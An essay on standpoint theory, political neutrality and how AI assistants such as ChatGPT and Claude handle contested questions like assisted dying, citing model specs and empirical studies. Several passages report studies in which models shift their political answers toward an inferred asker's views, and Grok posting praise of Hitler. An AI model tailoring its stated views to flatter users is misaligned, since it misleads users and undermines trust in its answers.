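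These replies remove the contradiction, but someone still has to pick out the better views. Helen Longino, another philosopher of science, objected that standpoint theorists cannot do so without arguing in a circle, because the standard they use to decide which standpoints to trust also comes from a standpoint. Rolin, in *Philosophy of Science*, describes an empirical test that Elizabeth Anderson has suggested. Under this test, a value serves research well if it leads investigators to a wider range of evidence, including evidence against their own views, and does not fix the conclusion beforehand.

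Anderson's test works for questions of fact. But Rolin also reports Miriam Solomon's objection that it measures whether a value is fruitful for research, not whether it is morally right. This distinction matters for contested value questions. Researchers who start from the lives of disabled people might discover forms of pressure on the dying that others had missed. This discovery would not settle how much weight a law on assisted dying should give to that pressure and how much to personal choice.

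### Whose standpoint, and how good is the evidence?

Hartsock wrote about women in general, and critics soon asked which women she meant. María Lugones and Elizabeth Spelman argued in 1983 that theories of "the" woman's viewpoint described fairly privileged white women and presented their outlook as everyone's. This is the charge of essentialism, the mistake of assuming that all members of a group share a fixed nature. Standpoint theorists had themselves criticized science for presenting one group's outlook as everyone's.

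Most standpoint theorists accepted that women do not all share one standpoint. Harding writes that feminist research starts from many women's lives, some of which conflict, and Haraway denies that there is a single feminist standpoint. But if every group divides into smaller ones with their own standpoints, researchers can no longer use the theory to decide where to begin. Catharine MacKinnon answers that women who experience sexism differently still have sexism in common. A researcher can therefore study that common problem without assuming that women agree about it.

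The advantage claim has narrowed in a similar way. Its defenders now say that a marginal position sometimes helps with particular problems, and they have tried to make this precise enough to test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research on why so few women work in science, where investigators with a feminist standpoint produced theories that fitted the evidence better than those of other researchers. Such case histories show that a marginal starting point can help, but they cannot show how often it misleads.

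Standpoint theory's successes also have a simpler explanation. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins described Black women in her field as "outsiders within", who noticed what their white male colleagues had missed. Love of All Wisdom's *Being marginalized doesn't make you smarter* (2026) agrees that they did, but argues that their insights were especially valuable because sociologists had left these women out. On this account, a discipline can fix the problem by including a wide range of experience, without ranking any of it above the rest. Both explanations give a reason to include marginalized people, but the evidence does not clearly favor either one, because the people said to have an advantage were also the people who had been left out.

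### Táíwò on who gets into the room

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò accepts the core of standpoint theory but objects to how people practise it. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, he recalls a journalist, Helen, who offered to give him a story because he is Black and she is not. The story was about a kind of poor neighbourhood that neither of them had grown up in. Táíwò is a professor whose parents came to the United States as skilled immigrants, and he thinks the differences between his life and the lives of the people in the story also made Helen likely to offer it to him. He writes that if he had grown up in such a neighbourhood, they probably would not have been on the phone together.

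Táíwò's general point is that schools, immigration rules and prisons filter who reaches a newsroom or a university, so the members of a group who arrive there are often unlike those who do not. Deferring to them, he argues, gives more power to the group's elite and lets everyone else avoid responsibility for thinking the matter through. Jacobin's interview with him, *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò* (2022), is headlined "Oppression Is Not a Prep School".

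Táíwò prefers the example of Flint, Michigan, which changed its water supply in 2014. Within a month, residents reported discoloured water with an alarming smell. The state's environmental agency, which had fifty trained scientists, insisted that the water was safe. Residents collected samples and worked with outside scientists, whose laboratory tests proved the agency wrong. Residents knew from experience that something was wrong, but they needed chemistry to show that it was lead. The case fits Harding's view that marginalised lives provide the problems for research. It also shows that listening to people can mean helping them find an answer, rather than asking one of them to speak for the rest.

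### Longino's alternative

Longino moves objectivity from the individual to the community. Evidence supports a hypothesis only together with background assumptions, and values can slip in through those assumptions without anyone noticing. Other people, with other values, are more likely to spot them. A community is therefore objective to the degree that it meets four conditions, which Rolin lists:

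- It has publicly recognised places for criticism.
- Its members respond to the criticism.
- They share standards, including agreement with the evidence.
- They treat one another as intellectual equals, apart from differences in expertise.

This avoids the need to rank standpoints in advance, but it is not a complete solution. Critics say it offers little to scientists stuck in a community that does not meet the conditions. Daniel Hicks points out that racists and sexists in a minority could demand a hearing for the sake of objectivity. Rolin thinks the theory can answer both worries. The second worry resembles the problem editors face with Hallin's spheres, where they must decide which views deserve a reply.

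### Does a language model have a standpoint?

Writers on AI have drawn on this tradition since at least 1995, when, according to *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Alison Adam proposed feminist epistemology as an alternative approach to AI. The fullest recent attempt is *From Bias to Positionality*, by Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026). They argue that "bias" is the wrong word for much of what language models do, because it means a departure from a standard, and open-ended conversation has none. They ask instead what position a model's text comes from, and answer that this position builds up in layers, from the training text to the conversation itself. They distinguish the outlook of a model's makers, the behaviour the makers intend and the behaviour that results, and they state that models are not people.

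A rival idea comes from Neuman, who thinks language models offer a view from everywhere. A model contains "representations of many social identities without personally inhabiting any one of them", and Neuman believes this gives it a moral standpoint that no individual human can have. This has some merit, since no person has read so widely or can switch so easily between voices. But text is not a fair sample of humanity. Táíwò, who was not writing about AI training, mentions that 44 per cent of the world's population had no internet access. Those people can have contributed little to the text that developers collect online, and raters and rules then narrow the result further. Decades earlier, Haraway described relativism as being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere, and her description fits Neuman's proposal well.

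*A database to support the evaluation of gender biases in GPT-4o output* (2025) goes further than Murray-Rust and colleagues by proposing to treat language models as knowing subjects with standpoints of their own "for methodological reasons". The study collected answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o over six months in 2024 to look for gender bias. Assuming that the model has a standpoint may help investigators look for patterns, but they could find the same patterns without that assumption. In *And Then the Hammer Broke* (2024), an essay on machine ethics, the god trick depends on people mistaking a model's output for objective knowledge.

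The founders of standpoint theory never applied it to chatbots, but one can infer from the theory that its three claims do not transfer equally well. Situated knowledge transfers in a reduced form, because a model's answers depend on how people made and instructed it, whether or not it knows anything. The advantage claim does not transfer, because Hartsock based it on the work women do, and a model has never cared for a child or a dying parent. But just as Hegel could think about slavery without being a slave, a model can retrieve questions that carers have raised in writing.

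The claim that standpoints are achieved is the hardest to apply to a model, which takes part in no struggle and belongs to no group. If a user asks an assistant to answer as a disabled campaigner would, the answer may be informative, but it imitates a standpoint that other people achieved. Haraway warned against appropriating the vision of less powerful people while claiming to see from their position.

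The people who build models do have social positions, and the theory applies to them directly. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) examine what happens when the people who label training data disagree, for instance about whether a message is hateful. Developers often keep the majority's label and discard the rest. This can remove the judgements of those who know most about the matter. Fazelpour and Fleisher cite systems that marked African American English as toxic or failed to recognise homophobic messages. They recommend recording disagreements and the reasons for them. They also caution that belonging to a marginalised group is not the same as having its standpoint, so hiring one labeller from each group would not be enough.

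### What supports disclosure, and what supports many voices

The idea of situated knowledge gives the best support for disclosure. *Towards Feminist Intersectional XAI* (2023), a paper on explaining AI systems, argues that people can hold a claim to account if they know where it comes from. Murray-Rust and colleagues add that people tend to believe language models more than they should, which makes knowing the source of a claim even more useful. They describe a proposal by Conti and Seele for an "AI Positionality Statement", in which programmers would set out their assumptions and political biases for users.

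Harding's argument implies that a company's statement of its own assumptions is least likely to include those that all its staff share, so outsiders would have to help find them. The idea of situated knowledge also supports disclosing how developers made a model more than having the model announce an opinion, because a bare statement that assisted dying should be legal leaves out the raters and rules that helped produce it.

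Standpoint theory also does not rule out balanced answers. Harding's complaint is about values that nobody in a community questions, whereas on a contested question the main disagreement is already explicit. If her reasoning applies to assistants, the greater danger is in the assumptions both camps share and in how assistants decide which questions count as contested. An assistant giving a balanced answer could meet part of Haraway's demand by explaining how it selected the positions it presents.

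The advantage claim supports including a wide range of people when developers collect data and test models, especially people with direct experience of the facts in dispute. Longino's account supports broader inclusion and adds a duty to respond to what people say, so a developer that consulted thousands of people and changed nothing would fail her conditions. Neither argument gives any group the authority to settle a question of value.

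The achievement claim counts against the shortcuts of giving an assistant a marginalised identity and treating one consultant as the voice of a group. Táíwò's warning applies especially to the second, because the people an AI company can most easily invite to a meeting are seldom those with the least power. The achievement claim alone does not support either disclosure or including more voices.

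## How a neutral answer is defined and produced

A developer that wants neutral answers has to break that aim into decisions an assistant can make for each question: whether the question is contested, which positions to include, how much space to give each, what words to use to describe them, and whether to reach a conclusion. A model may not make these decisions one at a time, but a reader can see the result of each in the finished answer. Mistakes in the early decisions do the most damage, because careful wording can't make up for leaving a position out.

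### Deciding whether a question is contested

Schoolteachers make this decision whenever they choose between teaching an answer and holding a discussion, and philosophers of education have proposed two rival tests for it. Under the behavioural test, a question is controversial if substantial numbers of people disagree about it. The philosopher Robert Dearden objected in 1981 that any group, however ignorant, could then make a question controversial by insisting on a different answer. He preferred an epistemic test, under which a question is controversial only if people can reasonably hold opposing views on it, given the available evidence and arguments.

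Both tests count assisted dying and abortion as controversial, but they give different results for slavery in 1850, when millions of Americans defended it. The behavioural test would have required a teacher to present two sides, while the epistemic test would have let the teacher say that slavery was wrong. Michael Hand, who defended the epistemic test in 2008, used it to argue that schools should teach that homosexuality is morally acceptable. Many people disagreed, but he held that the arguments against it fail.

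The behavioural test is easy to apply with an opinion poll, and the developer doesn't have to decide who is reasonable. But polls in Sweden and Uganda show large majorities on opposite sides of the question Hand discussed, so the test could count it as settled in both countries, with opposite answers. A well-funded campaign can also create disagreement about a plain fact. The epistemic test resists such campaigns, but whoever applies it to a question of value may find little evidence to consult and will probably fall back on their own moral views.

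OpenAI has tried to separate contested moral questions from settled ones by example. In its *Model Spec* (2025), since replaced by a newer edition, the company told its assistant to answer "Should euthanasia be legal?" with context such as laws and cultural views, generally without taking a stance. It told the assistant to say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong, because they are fundamental human rights violations. This human rights test works for slavery, but it cannot sort every moral question, because people also disagree about which rights exist. Many opponents of abortion think it violates a right to life, and many supporters think banning it violates women's rights.

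OpenAI also warned against finding controversy where there is none. For example, an assistant asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports should just say yes. In a harder example, a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day. OpenAI approved a reply that began "Absolutely!" and rejected one that turned to marginalised communities and the work still to be done. Some Americans object to the celebration, so the approved reply takes a side against them. It is probably still the better reply to someone who wants reassurance, but neither test of controversy depends on what the user wants.

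### Choosing positions and giving them space

Fisher and colleagues call presenting all reasonable viewpoints "reasonable pluralism", a term they borrow from John Rawls. Rawls expected any free society to contain conflicting but reasonable outlooks, and he deliberately left "reasonable" vague. A developer has to be more exact, because an answer that includes every outlook is too long to use, and one that includes only two will leave some people out. On assisted dying, for instance, some people want a law that, unlike the one the Commons rejected, covers patients with years to live. Others would accept legalisation only after every dying patient can get good palliative care.

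An answer can also include a side but leave out its main argument. In 2025 OpenAI offered a model answer to "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" The case for higher taxes included both revenue and fairness, but the case against covered only economic harm, such as lower investment and money moving abroad. It left out the argument, which many opponents also believe, that people are entitled to keep what they earn, whatever the economic effects.

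If an assistant has 300 words for assisted dying in a country where 70 per cent of people want to legalise it, equal space gives each side 150 words, while space in proportion to popularity gives supporters 210 and opponents 90. OpenAI asked in 2025 for attention in proportion to both "acceptance and evidential support", but a popular belief can have weak evidence. Evidence offers little guidance on a pure question of value, so the majority's case gets more room because more people already accept it. Wikipedia's editors give each view space according to its prominence in reliable published sources. That suits an encyclopedia whose editors can argue about sources in public, but the people who write those sources are not a cross-section of society.

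If an assistant gives every position equal space, which seems the fairest rule for values, the split between supporters and opponents depends on how it counts positions. For example, a 300-word answer on assisted dying might treat people who oppose it on principle and people who oppose it only because of weak safeguards as holding separate positions. With supporters as the third position, each gets 100 words, so opponents get 200 words in total and supporters get 100.

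### Choosing words and deciding whether to conclude

The words used to report an argument can favour a side even when the argument is stated accurately. "Opponents point out" suggests that they are right, "opponents claim" that they may not be, and "opponents fear" that they have a feeling rather than a reason. Using each side's name for itself works unless the name contains an argument, as "pro-life" and "pro-choice" do. Even a standard clinical word such as "fetus" can seem to take a side, because some opponents of abortion hear it as a refusal to admit that there is a child.

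In 2025, OpenAI told its assistant to avoid subjective terms on sensitive topics unless it was quoting or citing someone. One example concerned the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The approved answer reported that communities value jirgas and that some of their rulings have drawn criticism on human rights grounds. OpenAI rejected an answer that said modern courts should probably replace jirgas.

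An answer can take a side in its last sentence without appearing to conclude anything. Many balanced answers end by saying that the question depends on how readers weigh one value against another, such as, in the case of assisted dying, personal choice against the protection of people at risk. Someone who believes that helping a person to die is always wrong does not think there is anything to weigh, so this ending describes the dispute as the other side sees it.

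An answer that only states facts can also seem to take a side. Fisher and colleagues imagine a user asking what share of a budget should go to schools. The assistant avoids the question by saying that the current share is 30 per cent, and the user may take this as approval of the figure.

Users often ask what the assistant thinks. In 2025 OpenAI accepted two replies to "Do you believe in affirmative action?" In one, the assistant says it has no opinions on the matter and offers to present several perspectives. In the other, it calls the topic complex, summarises both cases and asks for the user's view. The first reply is risky, because a model that denies having opinions may still have a measurable lean. If a user insisted on a side, OpenAI's example had the assistant flip an imaginary coin, which at least shows that the choice is arbitrary.

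### Why full neutrality is impossible, and whether that matters

Fisher and colleagues conclude from difficulties like these that full political neutrality is impossible. They object that silence helps the stronger side and that the middle is itself a position. They also argue that neutrality contradicts itself, because anyone who recommends it already endorses tolerance and civility, which not everyone values. For example, a believer who thinks heresy deserves no hearing will not see an answer that gives it a fair hearing as neutral. They add that developers cannot remove every technical source of a political lean.

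One proposal for approximating neutrality draws on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Raz imagined a war between the Reds and the Blues, in which a third country has been selling food to the Reds and nothing to the Blues. The country helps the Reds more than the Blues if it keeps selling, but hinders the Reds more if it stops. Whether it is neutral seems to depend on the baseline against which its conduct is compared. Raz himself opposed neutrality as a principle of government. He thought that the state should help its citizens to lead good lives, which requires some judgement about which lives are good.

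An assistant also has to choose a baseline for what readers know. It could assume they know nothing about the subject and give both cases the same space, or it could start from what most of them already know and spend more time on the less familiar case. An answer that is neutral by one of these baselines favours one side by the other.

Neutrality can be a useful aim even though complete neutrality is impossible. Developers can reduce rater bias and random variation, though they cannot eliminate them. Neutrality itself involves a commitment to tolerance, but an assistant can hold that commitment and still favour neither side on assisted dying. The lack of an agreed baseline for measuring neutrality is a more serious problem. Even so, some comparisons give the same result under every plausible baseline. An answer that calls opponents of assisted dying religious fanatics is less neutral than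 the same answer without the insult, whatever one assumes readers already know. Given these limits, a company cannot defend an unqualified claim that its model is neutral, but it can defend the narrower claim that it has removed a particular bias, if it says how it measured the change.

### Eight approximations and their costs

Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques for getting closer to neutrality. Some apply to a single answer, some to everything one system produces, and one to all the AI systems in use. Using their own judgement rather than measurements, they rated each technique on utility, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency (people's control over what information they get).

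| Technique | What happens | Qualities it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Utility, user agency |
| Avoidance | The model gives related information but no direct answer | Clarity, user agency |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | The model answers and labels the answer's bias | Safety, fairness |
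| Uniform neutrality | The system answers everyone in much the same way | User agency |
| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets a system that shares the user's own bias | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | The developer describes the bias of the whole system | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | People can choose among systems with different biases | Safety, clarity |

Uniform neutrality, one of the techniques, is formally defined as *M*(*x*|*K*) ≈ *M*(*x*|*L*), where *M* is the system, *x* is the question, and *K* and *L* are two sets of information about the person asking. An assistant whose answers change with its memory of the user may fail this condition. The condition does allow an assistant to give everyone the same one-sided answer. Neutrality through diversity, another of the techniques, requires the answers of different systems to vary by more than some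 threshold. Every system could still be biased, as newspapers were when each supported a party, so people would need to use more than one to get a range of views.

No technique has all five qualities, and none is rated as both safe and preserving user agency. By these ratings, a developer cannot protect people from slanted or misleading political material without also reducing their control over what they read.

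The developer also has to decide when to use each technique. One option is a fixed decision tree, with rules such as avoiding a question when a balanced overview isn't possible. Outsiders can inspect such a tree, but it is rigid, so it works well for "Where can I vote?" and poorly for less straightforward questions. Its designer's biases also affect every answer it is used to produce. Refusals need particular care, because a model that refuses requests from only one side is biased overall, even though no single refusal is.

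### Maximum equal approval

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) defines neutrality by the approval of people on each side, which avoids the need for a zero point. Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, calls this standard "maximum equal approval". Under it, an assistant asked about a controversial topic should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on every side.

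Stray's survey would ask people whether an answer fairly represents their view among others, not whether it is the answer they want. So a committed opponent of assisted dying could say yes to an answer that also makes the case for it.

He rejects two simpler standards. The first is to train a model to have no effect on anyone's opinions, but this would reward the model for hiding good arguments, or even lying, whenever the truth might change a reader's mind. The second is to require only that statements be true, but a writer can mislead people by choosing which true statements to include.

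The idea comes from Wikipedia, where volunteers who disagree about a subject still have to agree on one article about it. In a passage that Stray quotes, Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy treats fairness as an "empirical issue, not a philosophical one". A text passes if all the main participants in a dispute can agree that it presents their views accurately and as completely as the context permits, even if they disagree with one another. Stray turns this test into a number so that developers can compare answers without waiting for editors to reach a consensus.

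Here is how it would work for "Should assisted dying be legal?", with invented approval rates:

| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve |
|---|---|---|
| A: three paragraphs on choice and suffering, one sentence on the risks | 90% | 40% |
| B: both cases, each in terms its own side would use | 60% | 60% |
| C: one sentence noting that people hold different views | 25% | 25% |

Answer B is the best of the three. C treats the sides equally, but few people on either side think it represents their view. If the two sides are the same size, A has the highest average approval, at 65 per cent compared with 60 per cent for B. A developer that trained a model to please the average reader would therefore choose A, the one-sided answer, and would have even more reason to do so if most readers were supporters.

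But strict equality can rule out an answer that both sides like better. Suppose an editor improves B, and approval rises to 75 per cent among supporters and 65 per cent among opponents. The percentages are no longer equal, so the strict rule would require keeping the old version. It would be more sensible to compare each answer's approval rate on the side that likes it least, and choose the answer for which that rate is highest. This is close to another of Stray's formulations, "the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously".

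Stray tried the idea on a much harder question by asking one of Meta's small Llama models whether the war in Gaza was a genocide. He repeated the question until he had three different answers. In one the model concluded that it was not, in another that it might be, and in the third it gave arguments on both sides. He thinks the third is probably the right default, though only a survey could confirm it. He also warns that the best achievable score might be perhaps 20 per cent on each side, because people with strong views tend to see even careful reporting as biased against them. Low scores on such a question would not prove that the answer was poor.

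Surveys on every question would be impractical, so Stray suggests training a model to predict what each side would say. Developers already train models to predict which of two answers a rater would prefer, so this would need little new technology. But it would replace people's judgements with a model's predictions of them, and those predictions could be least accurate for small groups that have written little.

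Someone still has to decide which groups count as sides. Stray would include positions that many people hold, or that have serious consequences for many people, and would give each group equal standing whatever its size. He bases this on the "equal dignity" of the people who hold the views, though he does not think all views are equally good, and he compares the assistant to a mediator who must keep everyone's trust. The Community Notes system on the social network X finds the groups from data, using past ratings to work out which users usually disagree.

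### When one side approves only of a false statement

Suppose someone asks whether schools should require the measles vaccine, and most opponents feel fairly represented only by an answer that leaves open whether the vaccine causes autism. Anders Hviid and colleagues followed more than 650,000 Danish children and reported in 2019 that the vaccine does not increase the risk of autism. An answer that includes this finding and makes a good case for parental choice might win approval from 80 per cent of supporters and 15 per cent of opponents. An answer saying that scientists are divided might get 40 per cent from each. With these figures, which are also invented, maximum equal approval and the rule based on the lowest approval rate both select the false answer.

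Stray expects answers with high equal approval to be accurate as well, because a side that cares about accuracy will reject an answer with mistakes in it. That holds when people can recognise the mistakes, but not when one side believes them. Stray is unsure what an assistant should do about the claim that the earth is flat, and says it would be tiresome to keep hedging a fact as well supported as the earth being round. Excluding fringe views would solve the flat-earth problem, but it would not deal with false beliefs that are widespread.

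Wikipedia's editors can report that many people believe the vaccine causes autism, and attribute the belief to them, while using reliable sources to decide what the article states as fact. Stray's formula has no such safeguard. An assistant could add one by first ruling out answers that contain false statements, then choosing the remaining answer with the highest equal approval. That answer might satisfy only a quarter of the opponents. Fisher and colleagues also warn that treating viewpoints evenly may require a system to include lower-quality information when one side's information is worse.

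Putting accuracy first also gives developers an excuse. A company that gets complaints from one side can reply that the people complaining are wrong about the facts, though to be believed it would have to name the false statement and show the evidence. It cannot give this reply on a pure question of value, where equal approval is most useful.

### The rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement for situations their instructions do not cover. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model can take a side on contested questions when asked but should otherwise approach them objectively.

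Taking a side could mean arguing for whichever side the user names, or it could mean giving the model's own verdict. OpenAI already allowed the first in 2025, when its examples included arguments for limiting buildings to three storeys and for Stalin as a good leader. The second would be a much larger change, and it fits less well with the judgement of Mowshowitz, who compared the two editions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, and so do little to teach the model how to handle difficult cases.

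The current rules warn the model against privately deciding what a user really wants, and they let it raise considerations that the user may have overlooked. On assisted dying, it could mention that doctors sometimes give mistaken prognoses to someone who had never thought about this, but not steer that person towards the conclusion it predicted they would reach. Constantin notes that most of OpenAI's rules are defaults that users and developers can change. In 2025 OpenAI gave the example of a business that tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and acknowledged that the business's customers might not know about the instruction.

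In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic compares the model to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serve people on both sides of deep divisions. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and not volunteer opinions on the most heated issues. If a user asks for its view, Claude may decline to share it while acknowledging that it has one, which is more candid than the denial of having a view that OpenAI accepted in 2025. Anthropic also wants Claude to be able to argue for a position in terms its supporters would recognise, which is close to Wikipedia's test applied to one side at a time.

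Anthropic limits this reticence mainly to questions on which reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. This is a version of Dearden's epistemic test, which Claude has to apply during the conversation. Where the evidence is clear, Anthropic wants Claude to state it plainly, even if some people will dislike it.

Other companies have been briefer. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said it wanted them to be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue. In 2025 xAI published the instructions it gives Grok, which for a time included a line telling the model not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The company deleted that line in July 2025, after Grok posted praise of Hitler.

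### Reticence without vagueness

Anthropic also tells Claude not to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy, and asks it to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Claude may still keep its opinions to itself, because Anthropic distinguishes vagueness from openly declining to share a view. "This is a complex issue with many perspectives" is vague because the reader cannot tell whether the assistant has a view, lacks the relevant facts or is avoiding a quarrel. If the assistant says that it would rather not share its view, the reader knows that it is withholding one. The answer can also include the strongest argument on each side and any well-established facts without becoming less clear.

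The two rules are harder to follow together when a question mixes facts and values, as the question about the safeguards in the Commons bill does. If doctors' prognoses were wrong very often, stating the error rate plainly would help one side so much that many readers would take it as a verdict. But an assistant that softened the figure to avoid that impression would break Anthropic's rule against vagueness.

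A persistent user can also ask about one part of the dispute at a time, such as whether coercion happens, whether a panel would detect it, or whether a slow death is worse than an early one. If Claude answers the factual questions and declines the rest, its refusals show which questions it regards as contested. Someone who thinks Claude has misclassified a question will see either cowardice about a fact or a moral opinion presented as fact. Anthropic's rules cover how Claude should behave once it has sorted the questions, but two people who fully accept those rules could still sort the questions differently.

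## What disclosing a perspective involves

A company that decides against neutrality still has to choose what to disclose. It can publish the rules it gives its model, or report which way the model leans in tests. The assistant can state the view behind a particular answer, or say where its sources stand politically. A user who reads one of these disclosures may learn nothing about what the others would cover.

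| Object of disclosure | Who discloses it | Where the user finds it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's rules and aims | The company | A behaviour document on its website |
| The model's measured lean | The company or outside researchers | A test report or research paper |
| The view behind one answer | The assistant | The answer itself |
| The leanings of the sources | The assistant, or a firm that rates publishers | Beside the links |

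Published rules describe the behaviour a company wants, and its models may behave differently. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company writes its rules up to about three months ahead of what its models do, and that training sometimes teaches a model behaviour that conflicts with the rules. OpenAI also promises never to use its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT to deliberately make answers less objective. That promise does not bind a campaign group that builds a product on the same model, and someone who asks the group's product about assisted dying will probably never see OpenAI's rules.

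A measured political lean describes the finished model, but only as an average over many questions. A model whose answers usually lean left could still give answers that oppose assisted dying. Companies also replace their models every few months, so a published score may describe a model that few people still use.

Disclosure is easiest to use when the assistant states its view in the answer, because readers see it when they need it. It fails if the stated view didn't shape the answer, and researchers can check whether it did only by experiment.

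Assistants that search the web usually link to the pages they used, and could label each publisher's politics. Somebody has to decide on those labels, and readers can learn little about one article from a label for the whole newspaper. Readers also can't tell from the links what the assistant left out. In August 2025 Trump Media added an AI search tool to its social network, Truth Social, using technology from the company Perplexity. The tool showed users its links, but Axios found that it relied heavily on conservative outlets such as Fox News, while Perplexity's own website drew on a wider range of sources for the same questions.

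### Whose perspective is it?

When an assistant writes "I think it should be legal", the user may not be able to tell whose opinion it is. It might reflect settled values in the model, the wording of the question, or the views of the company that developed the model.

The main evidence that models have settled values comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025), in which 23 models chose between pairs of outcomes. A model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C, and the largest models broke this rule less than 1 per cent of the time. Models also tend to give the same answer when a question is reworded. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five families of models gave the same moral verdict on both versions in at least nine of ten pairs of reworded scenarios, though ten pairs is a small sample. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using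 Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), models voted on motions from the Dutch and Norwegian parliaments. New wording changed some votes, mostly those of smaller models, but the models' overall political profiles remained stable.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) set a harder test. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model with coherent values should never become less likely to choose an outcome as that outcome improves, just as someone who would rather fund a hospice than a library should still choose the hospice after it improves. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41 per cent of comparisons, and in 59 per cent when it could reason before answering. The test is strict, since a single small dip in the likelihood of choosing an outcome counts as a failure. But a smaller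 version of the same model did better, at 74 per cent with reasoning, which is evidence against the idea that values simply become more coherent as models grow.

Models' answers change more when a rewording alters the political slant of a question than when it leaves the slant the same. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, replaced "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants" and made similar swaps on other disputed topics, while keeping the underlying question the same. Seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, switched sides between the two wordings in 16.9 per cent of pairs, and three closed models did so in 4.2 per cent. Answers also depend on the task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.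 The order of the models' priorities stayed broadly the same, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another, such as lives in different regions, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5.

Telling a model who is asking can reverse its apparent politics. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party. The models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70 to 77 per cent of the questions. That share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to between 85 and 93 per cent when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. Even when the asker gave no identity, the models may have been tailoring their answers to an assumed one. When asked which answer the asker wanted to hear,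 they picked the one Democrats favour 75 per cent of the time, and in a separate test they nearly always guessed that the asker was a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that a model's account of its own guesses is weak evidence, but the evidence for the reversal does not depend on those accounts.

One theory is compatible with both sets of results. In *The Persona Selection Model*, published by Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. The "I" in an answer would then be something like a character in a story, who can have a fairly steady outlook and still tend to agree with whoever they are talking to.

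The case that a model's view belongs to its company is strongest for DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 disputes. On all five questions about China, including Tibet and the treatment of Uyghurs, DeepSeek's model took the Chinese government's side, and most of the other models took the opposite side. But companies do not choose every view their models express. Changing the language of the question shifted the models' positions more than any other method Alali and colleagues tried, which suggests that some views come from the training text. Törnberg and Schimmel's six models, which came from five companies in two countries, including DeepSeek, all leaned left by default. The five companies probably did not all intend that lean.

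A company is still responsible for a leaning it did not intend its model to have, because it chose the training methods and can change them. The evidence fits a default tendency better than a conviction, because the leaning usually survives rewording of the question but often shifts towards the user's views, much more in some models than in others. An assistant honestly disclosing its perspective on assisted dying might therefore say, "Asked without any context, I usually come down in favour of legalising it, but I might answer differently if you had told me your politics," which would tell people more than "I think".

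### Kelly's four positions

Schoolteachers have argued for decades about whether to tell a class what they think. Dhillon's *The case against impartial university teaching* summarises four positions a teacher can take, which Kelly described in *Discussing Controversial Issues* (1986). Under exclusive neutrality, the teacher keeps a subject such as assisted dying out of the classroom. Under exclusive partiality, the teacher promotes one side. Under neutral impartiality, the teacher holds the discussion without giving an opinion. Under committed impartiality, the teacher gives an opinion but also gives rival views a fair hearing. Kelly considered this last position the most defensible of the four.

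EdCan's *Impartiality Without Illusions* distinguishes neutrality, which concerns the teacher's own stance, from impartiality, which concerns how the teacher runs the discussion. A teacher who keeps quiet about assisted dying can still steer the class by choosing what it reads, and one who states a view can still be fair to everyone who rejects it. An assistant's refusal corresponds to exclusive neutrality. Balanced and reticent answers are forms of neutral impartiality, and an answer that states a view along with the best case against it is an attempt at committed impartiality.

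Journell (2016), in *Making a Case for Teacher Political Disclosure*, defends Kelly's choice with observations from American classrooms. During the 2012 presidential election, he watched a supposedly neutral teacher who had privately told him he was voting for Barack Obama. The teacher's preference regularly showed in class, but only 11 of his 26 students identified it from what he had said. Eight more guessed correctly but couldn't point to anything he had said, and seven guessed wrongly or had no idea. Journell argues that students who don't notice a teacher's political leaning mistake the teacher's opinions for facts.

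In 2008 he had also studied two teachers who openly told their classes how they would vote. One was careful to give students' opinions equal weight. The other, an Obama supporter, called Republicans "evil". Surveys before and after found no shift towards either teacher's politics, and a conservative student said that the Obama supporter had made him more of a Republican. Two classes are too few to show that disclosure is harmless, particularly since most students already know how their parents vote and may be harder for a teacher to sway.

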